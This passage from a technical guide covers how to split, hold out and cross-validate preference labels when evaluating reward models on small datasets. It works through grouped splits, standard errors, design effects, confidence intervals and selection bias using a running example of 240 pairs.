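Holding out single pairs is appropriate if the reward model's job is to fill in missing comparisons between existing responses. For example, an expert might compare three of a prompt's six pairs of responses and leave the rest to the model. Park and Marcotte likewise accept a random split from anyone who is interested only in pairs whose members both appear in training and who states this limitation.

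### Splitting by group

To keep related labels together, the developer can use the following procedure.

1. For each label, record the prompt or conversation, the two responses or segments, and any episodes they came from. Record the annotator too if the model will have to predict the preferences of people who gave no training labels.
2. Link any two labels that share one of these items or whose prompts are near-duplicates.
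3. Treat all labels connected by links, directly or through other labels, as one group.
4. Assign whole groups to training or validation at random, separately for each type of case.
5. Count the groups that have labels on both sides. Kirin recommends this check, and the count must be zero.

In the running example, this gives 40 groups of six pairs, or fewer if some prompts are near-duplicates. If prompt 3 is a near-duplicate of prompt 17, and prompt 17 of prompt 29, all 18 of their pairs form one group. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. This rule finds prompts built from the same template but misses paraphrases. Forty prompts form 780 combinations of two, so a developer could sort these by embedding similarity and read the closest few dozen.

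Keeping only one pair per prompt is simpler. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response to each prompt in UltraFeedback, then set aside 10% of these pairs for the final evaluation and a quarter of the rest for choosing when to stop. A random split then cannot separate pairs from the same prompt, although near-duplicate prompts may still end up on different sides. This is reasonable for a large dataset, but it would leave only 40 of the 240 labels. Comparisons between the best and worst responses are also likely to be easier than most comparisons the model will face in use.

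### When the groups cross

The procedure fails if links connect nearly all the data. This often happens with comparisons between episodes, because each label links two episodes. A few hundred comparisons between randomly chosen segments can easily join all the episodes into one group.

The developer can then split the episodes instead of the labels. Suppose there are 240 comparisons, each between segments from two randomly chosen episodes, and the developer holds out a quarter of the episodes. About 135 comparisons (9/16) will have both segments from training episodes, and about 15 (1/16) will have both from held-out episodes. The other 90 or so will pair a training episode with a held-out one, so the developer has to discard them or report them as a separate test. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* describes the same kind of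 split for proteins, and uses the mixed pairs as its test with one protein seen in training.

The developer can avoid losing 90 of the 240 labels by splitting the episodes before collecting any labels and asking only for comparisons within each part. All 240 labels are then usable, for example 180 for training and 60 for validation.

Prompts and annotators can cross in the same way. Suppose four annotators share the 240 pairs so that each judges a quarter of the pairs in any set of prompts. Holding out ten prompts and one annotator then divides the labels as follows.

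| | Three training annotators | Held-out annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 30 training prompts | 135 | 45 |
| 10 held-out prompts | 45 | 15 |

After training on the 135 labels, the developer can report scores for new prompts, for a new annotator, and for both at once. A fourth score, for familiar prompts and annotators, would require holding out some of the 135. Park and Marcotte recommend all four when a pair consists of two different kinds of object, such as a protein and a drug. *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods* uses a similar four-way division for biological networks.

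With so few labels, we doubt all these scores are worth having. At 70% accuracy, a score from fifteen pairs has a standard error of about 12 points, even before allowing for how closely related the pairs are. It seems better to decide which kind of novelty matters most and split by that alone. Splitting only by prompt leaves 180 pairs for training and 60 for validation.

Another option is to give each annotator ten prompts of their own. Holding out an annotator then also holds out their prompts, and the developer discards no labels. However, if the score is low, the developer can't tell whether the new annotator or the new prompts caused it.

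### Splitting by annotator

The best-known evidence for holding out annotators comes from datasets whose examples were written by the annotators themselves. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained BERT, an early language model, on three such datasets. When they added the writer's identity to the input, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and by smaller amounts on the other two. BERT could also often recognise the most productive writers from the text alone, including one who had written 24% of OpenBookQA.

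Geva and colleagues then held out five OpenBookQA annotators at a time. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with random splits of the same size. On the other two datasets, it fell in only about half the cases. A new annotator's questions might be harder, so they also tested moving 10% to 30% of a held-out annotator's examples into training, using the most productive annotators and keeping the size of the training set constant. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, which difficulty alone can't explain.

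The effect should be weaker for preferences, because annotators who only choose between responses don't write any of the text. The exception is data in which the same person writes the prompts and judges the responses, as in the interface Anthropic used for its early preference data. Even without clues from writing style, a reward model can learn the tastes of the people who labelled its training set.

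Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models generalise to new labellers by dividing their labellers into five groups and holding out one group at a time. The models predicted the held-out group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training set. This 2.8-point drop is small compared with Geva and colleagues' results, but larger than the differences between many candidates a developer must choose between.

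More recent evidence comes from reward models that adapt to individual users. *LoRe* (2025) measures accuracy separately for users whose labels were in training and for new users, in both cases on prompts and responses that were not in training. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports both accuracies for eight methods. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 100 labelled examples per training user, the paper's own method scored 70.7% for training users and 70.1% for new users. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the scores were 83.0% and 81.0%.

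The gap on Chatbot Arena may have little to do with the users being new. Xu and colleagues also tested Skywork V2, a ready-made reward model that they apparently didn't train on either group's labels. It scored 80.3% on the existing users' comparisons and 76.9% on the new users', so the new users' comparisons were probably harder to begin with. A developer can run the same check by scoring a model trained on neither group's labels before blaming a drop on new annotators.

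These new users had also each supplied a few labels before the test (12 pairs on Chatbot Arena). *CoPL* (2025) likewise finds similar accuracy for training users and new users once the model has adapted to a few labels from each new user. These results are encouraging for a product that will ask newcomers for some comparisons, but less informative about an ordinary reward model, which scores a response the same way for every user. In *CoPL*, a model of that kind was right on 74.5% of the pairs that two groups of users labelled alike, but on only 49.9% of those they labelled differently. The effect of changing annotators will therefore depend on how often the annotators disagree.

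Researchers can study new users more cheaply by simulating them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses existing reward models in place of people and has each one label every example, so researchers lose little by discarding labels that cross a split. But disagreements between reward models may not resemble disagreements between people.

### When the same annotators may appear on both sides

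Holding out annotators is unnecessary if the same people will set the standard in use. If a company trains a reward model to stand in for the three reviewers who label its data, holding one of them out would remove useful training labels and underestimate how well the model will match the reviewers in use. The validation prompts should still be new. The same reasoning applies to a system with a fixed set of customers, but not to InstructGPT, which had to serve customers who were not in its training data.

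The 240 pairs come from a single expert, so the developer cannot split them by annotator. Holding out whole prompts shows how well the reward model predicts this expert's judgements on new prompts, which is enough if the expert's judgement is the standard. If the system is for a wider group, the developer also needs labels from other people in that group. Even a few dozen held-out comparisons from them would reveal a large disagreement.

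## How many labels to hold out

Holding out ten of the 40 prompts leaves 180 pairs for training and 60 for validation. Whether 60 pairs are enough depends on their purpose, because a rough estimate of one model's accuracy needs far fewer labels than a comparison of two similar models. Pairs from the same prompt are related, so both uses need more pairs than they would if every pair were independent.

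### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose each validation pair scores 1 if the reward model orders it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If the model's true accuracy is p, each score has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent scores add up, so the total over n pairs has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n gives the measured accuracy and divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error:

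standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 70% accuracy, the standard error with 60 independent pairs is √(0.21/60) = 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points. In large samples, the measured accuracy is within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±12 points. Halving its width would take four times as many pairs.

### Pairs from the same prompt

Some prompts are harder than others, so a model that gets one pair from a prompt wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong too. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two pairs from the same prompt, m the number of pairs per prompt, and V the variance of one score. The total score for a prompt then has a variance of mV from the individual pairs and m(m − 1)ρV from the correlations between them. Dividing the sum by mV, the variance for independent pairs, gives the design effect, a term from survey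 statistics:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With six pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.5, so the 60 pairs give about as much precision as 24 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.5, from 5.9 to 9.4 points, and the interval widens to about ±18 points. If the developer also reweights eight chat and two code prompts to match an even split in use, the effective sample size of 38 calculated earlier falls to about 15, and the interval widens to about ±23 points.

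The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and real correlations vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated a correlation of 0.74 between maths problems generated from the same template, but a typical value of 0.03 to 0.04 between coding tasks from the same software repository. The standard deviation of a model's maths score was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points with 100 problems from ten templates. Nominal 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent were about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

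*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that doesn't require a value for ρ. The developer subtracts the overall average score from each pair's score, adds up the differences for each prompt, and squares each prompt's sum. The developer then adds these squares together, takes the square root, and divides by n to get the clustered standard error. On three language model benchmarks, it was 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times the ordinary standard error. Many evaluations still seem to omit such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

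However, clustered standard errors are unreliable with only a few groups, and the developer has only ten validation prompts. Qiu tried a similar method that repeatedly resamples whole templates. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Estimating the correlation on other data and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect worked better, raising coverage to between 93% and 98%. For the coding tasks, the public results of ten other AI systems were enough to predict how much the spread would grow for a typical new system.

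The developer could similarly run a ready-made reward model on all 240 pairs and estimate the correlation ρ from its errors. This uses all 40 prompts and takes no labels away from training. The developer's own models may have a different correlation, as Qiu's systems did, so the estimate is useful only for planning.

The design effect also matters when buying new labels. Sixty labels, three from each of 20 prompts, have a design effect of 1.6 and are equivalent to about 38 independent pairs instead of 24. If generating prompts and responses is cheap, labelling one pair from each of 60 prompts would be better still.

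### Intervals for small validation sets

The rule of ±1.96 standard errors assumes that the measured accuracy follows a normal distribution, an approximation that fails in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes several of these failures. If a model orders all 12 code pairs correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%. If it orders 11 correctly, the interval runs from 76% to an impossible 107%. Even intervals that look reasonable tend to be too narrow. In simulations with 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

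Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for independent questions. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy p for which

|measured accuracy − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The Wilson interval is based on the standard error at each possible true accuracy instead of at the measured one, so its width is never zero. For 12 correct pairs out of 12, it runs from 76% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand is almost the same. It is the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number right) and 1 + (number wrong), which is the distribution for the true accuracy given the results.

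*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested these and other intervals in simulations for evalstats, a Python package for analysing small evaluations. The table shows the percentage of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value for right-or-wrong scores. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the data, and Jeffreys is a Bayesian interval with a slightly different starting assumption.

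| Interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1 | 80.3 | 87.5 | 91.3 |
| Bootstrap | 69.4 | 79.7 | 87.8 | 91.4 |
| Wilson | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| Jeffreys | 96.3 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 95.1 |

The simulated success rates ranged from 2% to 98%, and the normal approximation is worst near the extremes. Its intervals did better on samples from real benchmark results, with 84.9% coverage at 15 items and 94.9% at 100. A reward model that is right on 42 of 60 pairs is far from either extreme, and the choice between its normal interval (58% to 82%) and its Wilson interval (57% to 80%) hardly matters.

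Allowing for related pairs matters much more. A rough but easy correction is to use 24 instead of 60 in the Wilson formula, which gives an interval of 50% to 84%. The developer could barely rule out that the model is guessing. For a more careful analysis, Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own accuracy, which varies around an overall accuracy. Of the methods they tested on grouped questions, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size.

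Intervals are not much use for very small groups. Arawjo's package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the 12 code pairs. The developer would probably learn more by reading the model's mistakes on those pairs.

### Comparing two reward models on the same pairs

A developer usually wants to know which of two models is better, and can evaluate both on the same pairs. This removes much of the noise from the comparison, since a hard pair tends to lower both scores. Miller calls this a free reduction in variance and recommends it wherever practical.

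Let the difference on a pair be 1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. When two models order a pair differently, exactly one of them is right, so if they disagree on a share d of pairs, the average squared difference is d. If their true accuracies differ by δ, the variance is d − δ², and the standard error of the difference measured on n pairs is √((d − δ²)/n).

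For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving δ = 2.80 × standard error for n gives

n = 2.80² × (d − δ²)/δ²

Detecting a 3-point difference between two models that disagree on 20% of pairs requires 7.85 × 0.1991/0.0009, or about 1,700 independent pairs. If the developer tested each model on different pairs, each model would need about 3,700. Miller's example of a 3-point difference requires 969 questions because it assumes graded scores, which vary less than right-or-wrong ones. With six related pairs per prompt, the 1,700 could rise to more than 4,000. However, the design effect may be smaller for differences between models than for single scores, because the difficulty of a prompt partly cancels out.

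The developer's 60 pairs are far too few. If they were independent, they would contain about 12 disagreements, and one model would have to win at least ten of them for the result to be significant. Nine wins to three would not be enough, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 15% of the time. This way of comparing wins among the disagreements is called McNemar's test. Arawjo recommends a slightly less strict version called mid-p, which detected real differences more often in simulations (33% versus 28% of the time) and still kept the average false positive rate below 5%.

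For an interval on the difference, Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price that adds one win to each model and two pairs to the total before applying the normal formula. If one model wins eight disagreements and the other wins four, the measured difference is 6.7 points and the interval runs from about −5 to +18 points. In the simulations, the method's lowest coverage was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the paired Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend and 1.0% for the ordinary bootstrap. The bootstrap's lowest figure is extreme because the simulations deliberately included very lopsided cases, but Arawjo advises against using the bootstrap for any sample under 100.

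A developer who has to choose between two models doesn't need a significant result, though, because picking the one with the higher score is still better than tossing a coin. With 24 effective pairs and disagreement on 20% of pairs, the better model scores higher about 63% of the time if the true difference is 3 points, and 87% of the time if it is 10 points. Small validation sets can therefore separate very different candidates fairly well, but they are little help in choosing between candidates that are nearly equal.

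Researchers in semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, typically tuned their methods on validation sets much larger than the labelled training set, which someone short of labels could not do. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver et al., 2018) trained image classifiers on 1,000 labelled images of house numbers and evaluated each classifier on ten separate validation sets of each size. Validation sets of 1,000 images were large enough to distinguish some of the methods, but sets of 100, a realistic size for someone with 1,000 training labels, were not, even when the comparison used the differences between methods on the same images.

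They also calculated that measuring an error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take nearly 20,000 examples. That figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any error rate and is very conservative. At an error rate of 7%, close to what one of their methods achieved, the formula for standard error gives about 2,500 examples.

Later results were more encouraging. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) used validation sets of 235 to 600 images and found some methods clearly better than others, probably because the newer methods differed more in performance. *DMT* (2020) used 200 validation images and scored each correct answer by the model's probability for it, which helped to separate similar settings. Comparing reward models by validation loss is similar, but the loss also depends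 on how well calibrated each model's confidence is, so the model with the lowest loss may not order the most pairs correctly.

### The best of many candidates

The selection bias described earlier can be calculated for any number of candidates. Suppose 20 reward models are equally good and their measured accuracies have independent, normally distributed errors. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one model's score is less than x standard errors above its true accuracy. The probability that all 20 scores are below that level is Φ(x)²⁰, which equals one half when x = 1.82. The highest score therefore exceeds that model's true accuracy by more than 1.82 standard errors half the time. The average excess is 1.87 standard errors for 20 models, compared with 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

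If all 20 models were right on 70% of pairs and each measured accuracy had a standard error of 5.9 points, the highest measured accuracy would be about 81% on average. A developer who reported that figure would overstate the model's accuracy by 11 points.

Evaluating every candidate on the same pairs reduces this bias. An unusually easy validation set raises all the scores together without affecting the ranking, so only model-specific error contributes to the bias. For equally accurate models that disagree on a share d of pairs, this error has a standard deviation of √(d/(2n)). With 60 pairs and disagreement on 20% of them, the standard deviation is 4.1 points, and the bias falls from 11 points to 7.6. If the candidates differ only in their learning rate and disagree on 5% of pairs, the bias is 3.8 points. Related pairs increase the bias again, by a factor of up to 1.6 in this example.

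The error that all candidates share averages to zero over many validation sets, but the developer has only one, so the winner's score may still be several points too high or too low. Nested cross-validation, described in the next section, removes most of the selection bias without a separate test set.

To claim that one of the 20 models is better than the others, the developer has to allow for 190 possible comparisons. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for intervals, which here widens them from ±1.96 to about ±3.64 standard errors. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead analyses all the results together, using a statistical model that separates the effects of the models, the questions and the groups of questions. Miller's paired and clustered comparisons are special cases of this statistical model.

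With 60 validation pairs, it is usually better to try fewer candidates. Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance in a selection score matters at least as much as lack of bias, and each extra candidate adds another chance of choosing the wrong one because of noise. Testing five candidates that differ in kind uses the labels better than testing 20 variations on one.

### Mistakes in the validation labels

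The calculations so far assume that every label is right. Suppose that a share e of the validation labels is wrong, and that the mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A model with true accuracy a then agrees with the label in two ways. Either the model and the label are both right, with probability a(1 − e), or both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e. These add up to

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × a

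If label noise flips a fraction e of the preference labels, the measured accuracy gap between two models shrinks to 1 − 2e times the true gap. With 20% of labels wrong, a model that is right on 70% of pairs scores 62%, and a true gap of 3 points becomes 1.8.

Label noise shrinks the measured difference between the two models. It doesn't change how often they disagree, so the standard error of the difference stays almost the same. The required number of pairs therefore grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. The 1,700 independent pairs become about 2,700 if 10% of labels are wrong and about 4,800 if 20% are.

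If the label error rate e is known, a developer can estimate the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − 2e, but this increases the standard error by the same proportion, so the comparison is no more reliable. A developer can estimate e by having a second person label some of the pairs. If both people make mistakes independently and at the same rate, they agree on a share 1 − 2e(1 − e) of pairs, so 68% agreement implies an error rate of 20%. Measuring agreement precisely also takes many labels, about a thousand from experts in a case described later.

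The weak point is the assumption that labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the candidates' mistakes. If tired labellers tend to choose the longer response and one candidate has learned to do the same, the labellers' mistakes will favour that candidate. More labels from the same people would only make the wrong ranking look more certain, and second labels from people with the same habit wouldn't reveal the problem.

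### What held-out labels cost in training

A learning curve, which plots error against the number of training examples, shows how much accuracy a model loses when some labels are held out. *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law* (Frey and Fisher, 1999) found that the error of decision trees, a simple type of classifier, fell roughly as a power of the training set size. Each additional example therefore reduces the error by less, and the fitted curve can predict the error at other sizes.

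Suppose that a reward model trained on all 240 pairs would be right 70% of the time, and that its error rate is proportional to the number of training pairs raised to the power of −0.15. The exponent is made up, so a developer would have to estimate the real one by training on, say, 60, 120 and 180 pairs. The table is also based on a design effect of 2.5 and two candidates that disagree on 20% of pairs.

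| Held-out prompts | 95% interval, in points | Better model chosen, 3-point gap | Better model chosen, 10-point gap | Accuracy lost in training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±29 | 58% | 76% | 0.5 |
| 10 | ±18 | 63% | 87% | 1.3 |
| 20 | ±13 | 68% | 94% | 3.3 |

Holding out ten prompts instead of four lowers accuracy by 0.8 points because fewer labels are left for training. It also makes it easier to choose the better candidate. If the candidates differ by 3 points, this raises accuracy by only about 0.1 points on average, so the developer should keep the labels for training. If they differ by 10 points, the average gain is 1.1 points, which is more than the loss. Going from ten prompts to 20 isn't worthwhile in either case.

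Retraining the chosen model on all 240 pairs recovers the lost accuracy and so favours a larger validation set, despite the drawbacks mentioned earlier.

### Rules for the split ratio

Most people don't do this calculation. In *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2025) describe holding out 20% of the data as a convention, and argue that the size should instead balance the model's accuracy against the uncertainty of the estimate. In the running example, 20% would be eight prompts.

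Several rules relate the split to the complexity of the model. *Sample Observed Effects* (2021) quotes a 1997 scaling law by Isabelle Guyon, under which the share of data held out for validation should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of adjustable parameters. A model with four times as many parameters would have half the validation share, because it needs more training data. Another rule, derived for linear regression, sets the ratio of training data to test data at √p : 1, where p is the number of parameters in a regression that explains the data well.

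With nine parameters, the second rule gives a ratio of 3 : 1, so ten of the 40 prompts are held out. A linear scorer on a frozen language model has about a thousand weights, which gives a ratio of about 32 : 1 and leaves seven validation pairs. A language model with a billion trainable weights would be left with less than a hundredth of a pair. The last two results are absurd because the number of weights is the wrong measure. A pretrained model already contains most of what it needs, and nobody knows how many parameters' worth of information it has to learn from the preferences. The rules are still a useful reminder that a more flexible model needs a larger share of the labels for training.

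The best ratio also depends on the purpose of the split. *Test Set Sizing Via Random Matrix Theory* (2021) looks for the split that gives the most trustworthy error estimate in linear regression. It recommends training on about half of a medium-sized dataset and a smaller share of a larger one. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers a method that uses held-out data to attach a reliable range to each prediction. It finds that the customary equal split isn't generally the best, and proposes estimating the right ratio by trying different splits on subsamples.

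The regression result assumes independent examples, so a developer applying it to preference pairs should count prompts, not pairs. Theoretical work on model selection suggests that holding out one fixed share of the data is close to the best choice for a wide range of problems, and that the share matters most when the pattern being learned is complex relative to the amount of data. This may well be the case for a reward model with 240 pairs, which is a reason to measure the learning curve before holding out half of the prompts.

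## Cross-validation and its variants

Unlike a single split, cross-validation uses every label for both training and validation. It involves training several models, each with a different part of the data held out for validation. The developer with 240 pairs would get a score based on all 40 prompts and could still train the final reward model on all 240 pairs. However, each candidate needs several training runs, and the score's margin of error is hard to calculate.

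### Five folds of eight prompts

The basic version is called k-fold cross-validation.

1. Divide the labelled examples into k parts of about equal size, called folds.
2. Train the candidate on all the folds except one, and calculate its loss on each example in that fold.
3. Do the same for every other fold, starting again from the untrained candidate each time.
4. Average the losses over all n examples.

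In symbols,

cross-validation loss = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)/n

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i of the model trained without the fold that contains i. For accuracy, the developer replaces the loss with 1 for a correctly ordered pair and 0 for any other.

Grouped cross-validation puts related labels in the same fold, so the six pairs from a prompt stay together. Stratified cross-validation gives each fold roughly the same mix of cases. The developer can do both at once with five folds of eight prompts. The eight code prompts can't be split evenly across five folds, so three folds get two and the other two get one. Each model trains on 192 pairs, then ranks the two responses in each of the remaining 48.

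| Fold | Chat pairs right | Code pairs right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 of 36 | 8 of 12 | 81% |
| 2 | 22 of 36 | 7 of 12 | 60% |
| 3 | 28 of 36 | 5 of 12 | 69% |
| 4 | 35 of 42 | 6 of 6 | 85% |
| 5 | 28 of 42 | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| All | 144 of 192 | 30 of 48 | 72.5% |

A developer who had held out only fold 2 or only fold 4 would have formed a very different impression of the same candidate. Over all folds, the accuracy is 75.0% on chat and 62.5% on code, or 68.8% for the even mix of chat and code in use. Applying the importance weights to each fold separately would make a code pair in folds 4 and 5 count twice as much as one in the other folds, so it is better to apply them to the totals.

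With the design effect of 2.5 assumed earlier, 240 pairs are equivalent to 96 independent ones, compared with 24 when the developer holds out ten prompts. If the folds were independent, the chance of picking the better of two candidates would rise from 63% to about 75% for a 3-point gap, and from 87% to about 99% for a 10-point gap. The folds are not independent, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

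### How many folds, and how to form them

K-fold cross-validation scores models trained on only (k − 1)/k of the labels, so it tends to understate the accuracy of a model trained on all of them. The size of this bias depends on the learning curve. The table uses the invented curve from the previous section, in which a model trained on all 240 pairs is 70% accurate.

| Folds | Training runs per candidate | Training pairs per run | Accuracy understated by, in points |
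|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 120 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 192 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 216 | 0.5 |
| 40 (one prompt each) | 40 | 234 | 0.1 |

The last row is grouped leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one prompt at a time with all its data. Its error estimate has almost no bias from the size of the training set, but it takes a lot of compute if the model is slow to train. Its variance may be higher or lower than with five folds, depending on how much the trained model changes when a single prompt is removed. For a linear model fitted by least squares, a formula gives every leave-one-out error from a single fit, so no retraining is needed.

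Leave-one-out can also give a badly wrong accuracy estimate when the labels are classes. Suppose the developer has ten correct and ten incorrect solutions, and a useless classifier that always predicts the more common label in its training set. Leaving out a correct solution makes "incorrect" the more common label, and vice versa, so the classifier gets every held-out example wrong. Its leave-one-out accuracy is 0%, although its true accuracy is 50%. Stratified folds prevent this by keeping the classes balanced. The problem shouldn't arise with preference pairs, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores and can't default to a common label.

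Stratifying and grouping require no extra training runs. Stratifying mainly lowers the variance, because every fold includes code prompts. Grouping removes the leakage described earlier, so the score estimates accuracy on new prompts rather than on new pairs for old prompts.

A different random assignment of prompts to folds would give a different score. Repeated cross-validation removes this noise by averaging over several assignments, but it multiplies the computation and doesn't change the bias or remove the noise that comes from having only 40 prompts. Repeated random splitting is similar, but draws each training and validation split independently, so the developer can choose the size of the validation part and the number of runs separately. In k-fold cross-validation, adding runs makes each validation part smaller.

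### Why the folds are not independent

In the table of invented results, the standard deviation of the five accuracies is 10.5 points. A common calculation divides this by √5 to get a standard error of 4.7 points for their average. This assumes that the five results are independent, but any two models share 24 of their 32 training prompts, and the prompts that test one model help to train the other four. An unrepresentative prompt can therefore affect all five results.

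To see how much this matters, let V be the variance of the loss on a single held-out example, W the covariance between two examples in the same fold, and B the covariance between two examples in different folds. With m examples in each fold, the variance of the cross-validation score is

V/n + W × (m − 1)/n + B × (n − m)/n

With five folds, B has a weight of 0.8 and V a weight of 1/240, so even a small covariance between folds can dominate. A correlation of 0.01 between pairs in different folds would raise the standard error from 4.7 to 6.2 points.

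It would help to estimate B from the results, but Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator based on one run of cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of the data. Their argument needs only the formula above. A variance is quadratic in the losses, so it is enough to consider estimators that are weighted sums of products of two losses. If the true average loss is μ, these products have three possible expected values:

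- V + μ² for the square of a loss
- W + μ² for two losses in the same fold
- B + μ² for two losses in different folds.

The products must have total weights of 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n to give the right variance for all values of V, W and B. These weights add up to 1, so the estimator's expected value also includes μ². Removing μ² would require them to add up to 0, so no choice of weights can meet both requirements.

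The weighted sum is the square of the cross-validation score. Its expected value is the score's variance plus μ², and separating the two would take a second score from independent data. Some statisticians have proposed splitting the data in half and running cross-validation in each half to get one. According to *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021), this usually greatly overstates the standard error, because each model trains on less than half of the data.

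The theorem doesn't rule out biased estimates that work well in practice, but the usual one can be poor. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features, of which only four mattered, and ran ten-fold cross-validation on a penalised logistic regression. The nominal 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. If the same factor applied to the reward model, the 95% interval around 72.5% would grow from ±9 to ±15 points, not much narrower than the ±18 points from ten held-out prompts. Nobody knows the right factor for a fine-tuned language model with 240 pairs, so an interval from cross-validation is best treated as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

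Bates and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that comparing two models by cross-validation is, in some sense, easier than estimating the error of either one.

### Whose error cross-validation estimates

After cross-validation, the developer in the example will train a new model on all 240 pairs and use that one instead of the five. Bates and colleagues showed that, at least for linear regression, the cross-validation score is a better estimate of the average error of models trained by the same method on other datasets of the same size than of the final model's own error.

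The proof assumes ordinary least squares and normally distributed noise with constant variance. Under those conditions, the fitted coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals (the differences between the labels and the fitted values), given the inputs. The fitted model's true error depends only on its coefficients, and the cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, so the score contains no information about whether this particular fit is better or worse than average. A score from another dataset with the same inputs and freshly drawn labels would estimate the model's error just as well.

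The same result holds for the bootstrap and for a single split followed by retraining on all the data. When there are many more examples than features, the two kinds of error are nearly the same. A reward model with 240 pairs doesn't meet this condition, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover such a model. Bates and colleagues cite earlier observations that cross-validation tracks the error of the model at hand only weakly.

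The average over datasets is a sensible thing to estimate when choosing a training method, but it is less suitable for deciding whether one finished reward model is good enough to use. Test labels that the finished model never trained on measure that model directly, and cross-validation doesn't replace them.

### Separating choice from estimation

If the developer runs cross-validation on several candidates and reports the winner's score, that score has selection bias, as it would with a single validation set. With 240 pairs, the bias would be roughly 2 to 4 points for five equally good candidates that disagree on 20% of pairs. Nested cross-validation avoids this by treating the choice of candidate as part of training. For five candidates, it would work as follows.

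1. Set aside one of the five folds, with eight prompts.
2. Divide the other 32 prompts into four folds of eight, and use ordinary cross-validation on these to choose the best candidate.
3. Train that candidate on all 32 prompts and measure its accuracy on the eight prompts set aside.
4. Repeat this for the other four folds, choosing afresh each time, and average the results.

Prompts in the outer fold are not used to choose the candidate tested on them, so its score is not inflated by selecting for a chance fit to those prompts. The unbiased procedure in Cawley and Talbot's experiments likewise repeated the choice of settings within every trial instead of making it once on all the data.

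The average over the five rounds estimates how well the whole procedure, including the choice of candidate, works with 32 labelled prompts. It isn't the accuracy of any one candidate, because the rounds may pick different winners. Different winners are a warning that the labels can't separate the candidates. The estimate is still biased by training on fewer labels, and the folds are still dependent.

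Each round takes 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 training runs, or 105 in total. To choose a candidate, the developer must then run ordinary cross-validation on all 40 prompts and train the winner, which takes another 26 runs. With only two or three candidates, it may be better to skip the nesting and allow for a few points of bias.

Bates and colleagues use the name nested cross-validation for a different method, which estimates how wide the confidence interval should be. They run cross-validation on the data outside a fold, compare the result with the loss on that fold, and calculate the width from these differences over many random splits. In their simulations, the intervals had approximately the right coverage in many cases where the usual ones failed. The method is practical for linear models but hardly for fine-tuning, because it requires many training runs.

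### Validating on labels that a resample leaves out

Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward predictors, usually three, and held out 1/e of the labels for each, instead of using folds or a common validation set. Each predictor trained on n comparisons drawn at random with replacement from a database of n, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all.

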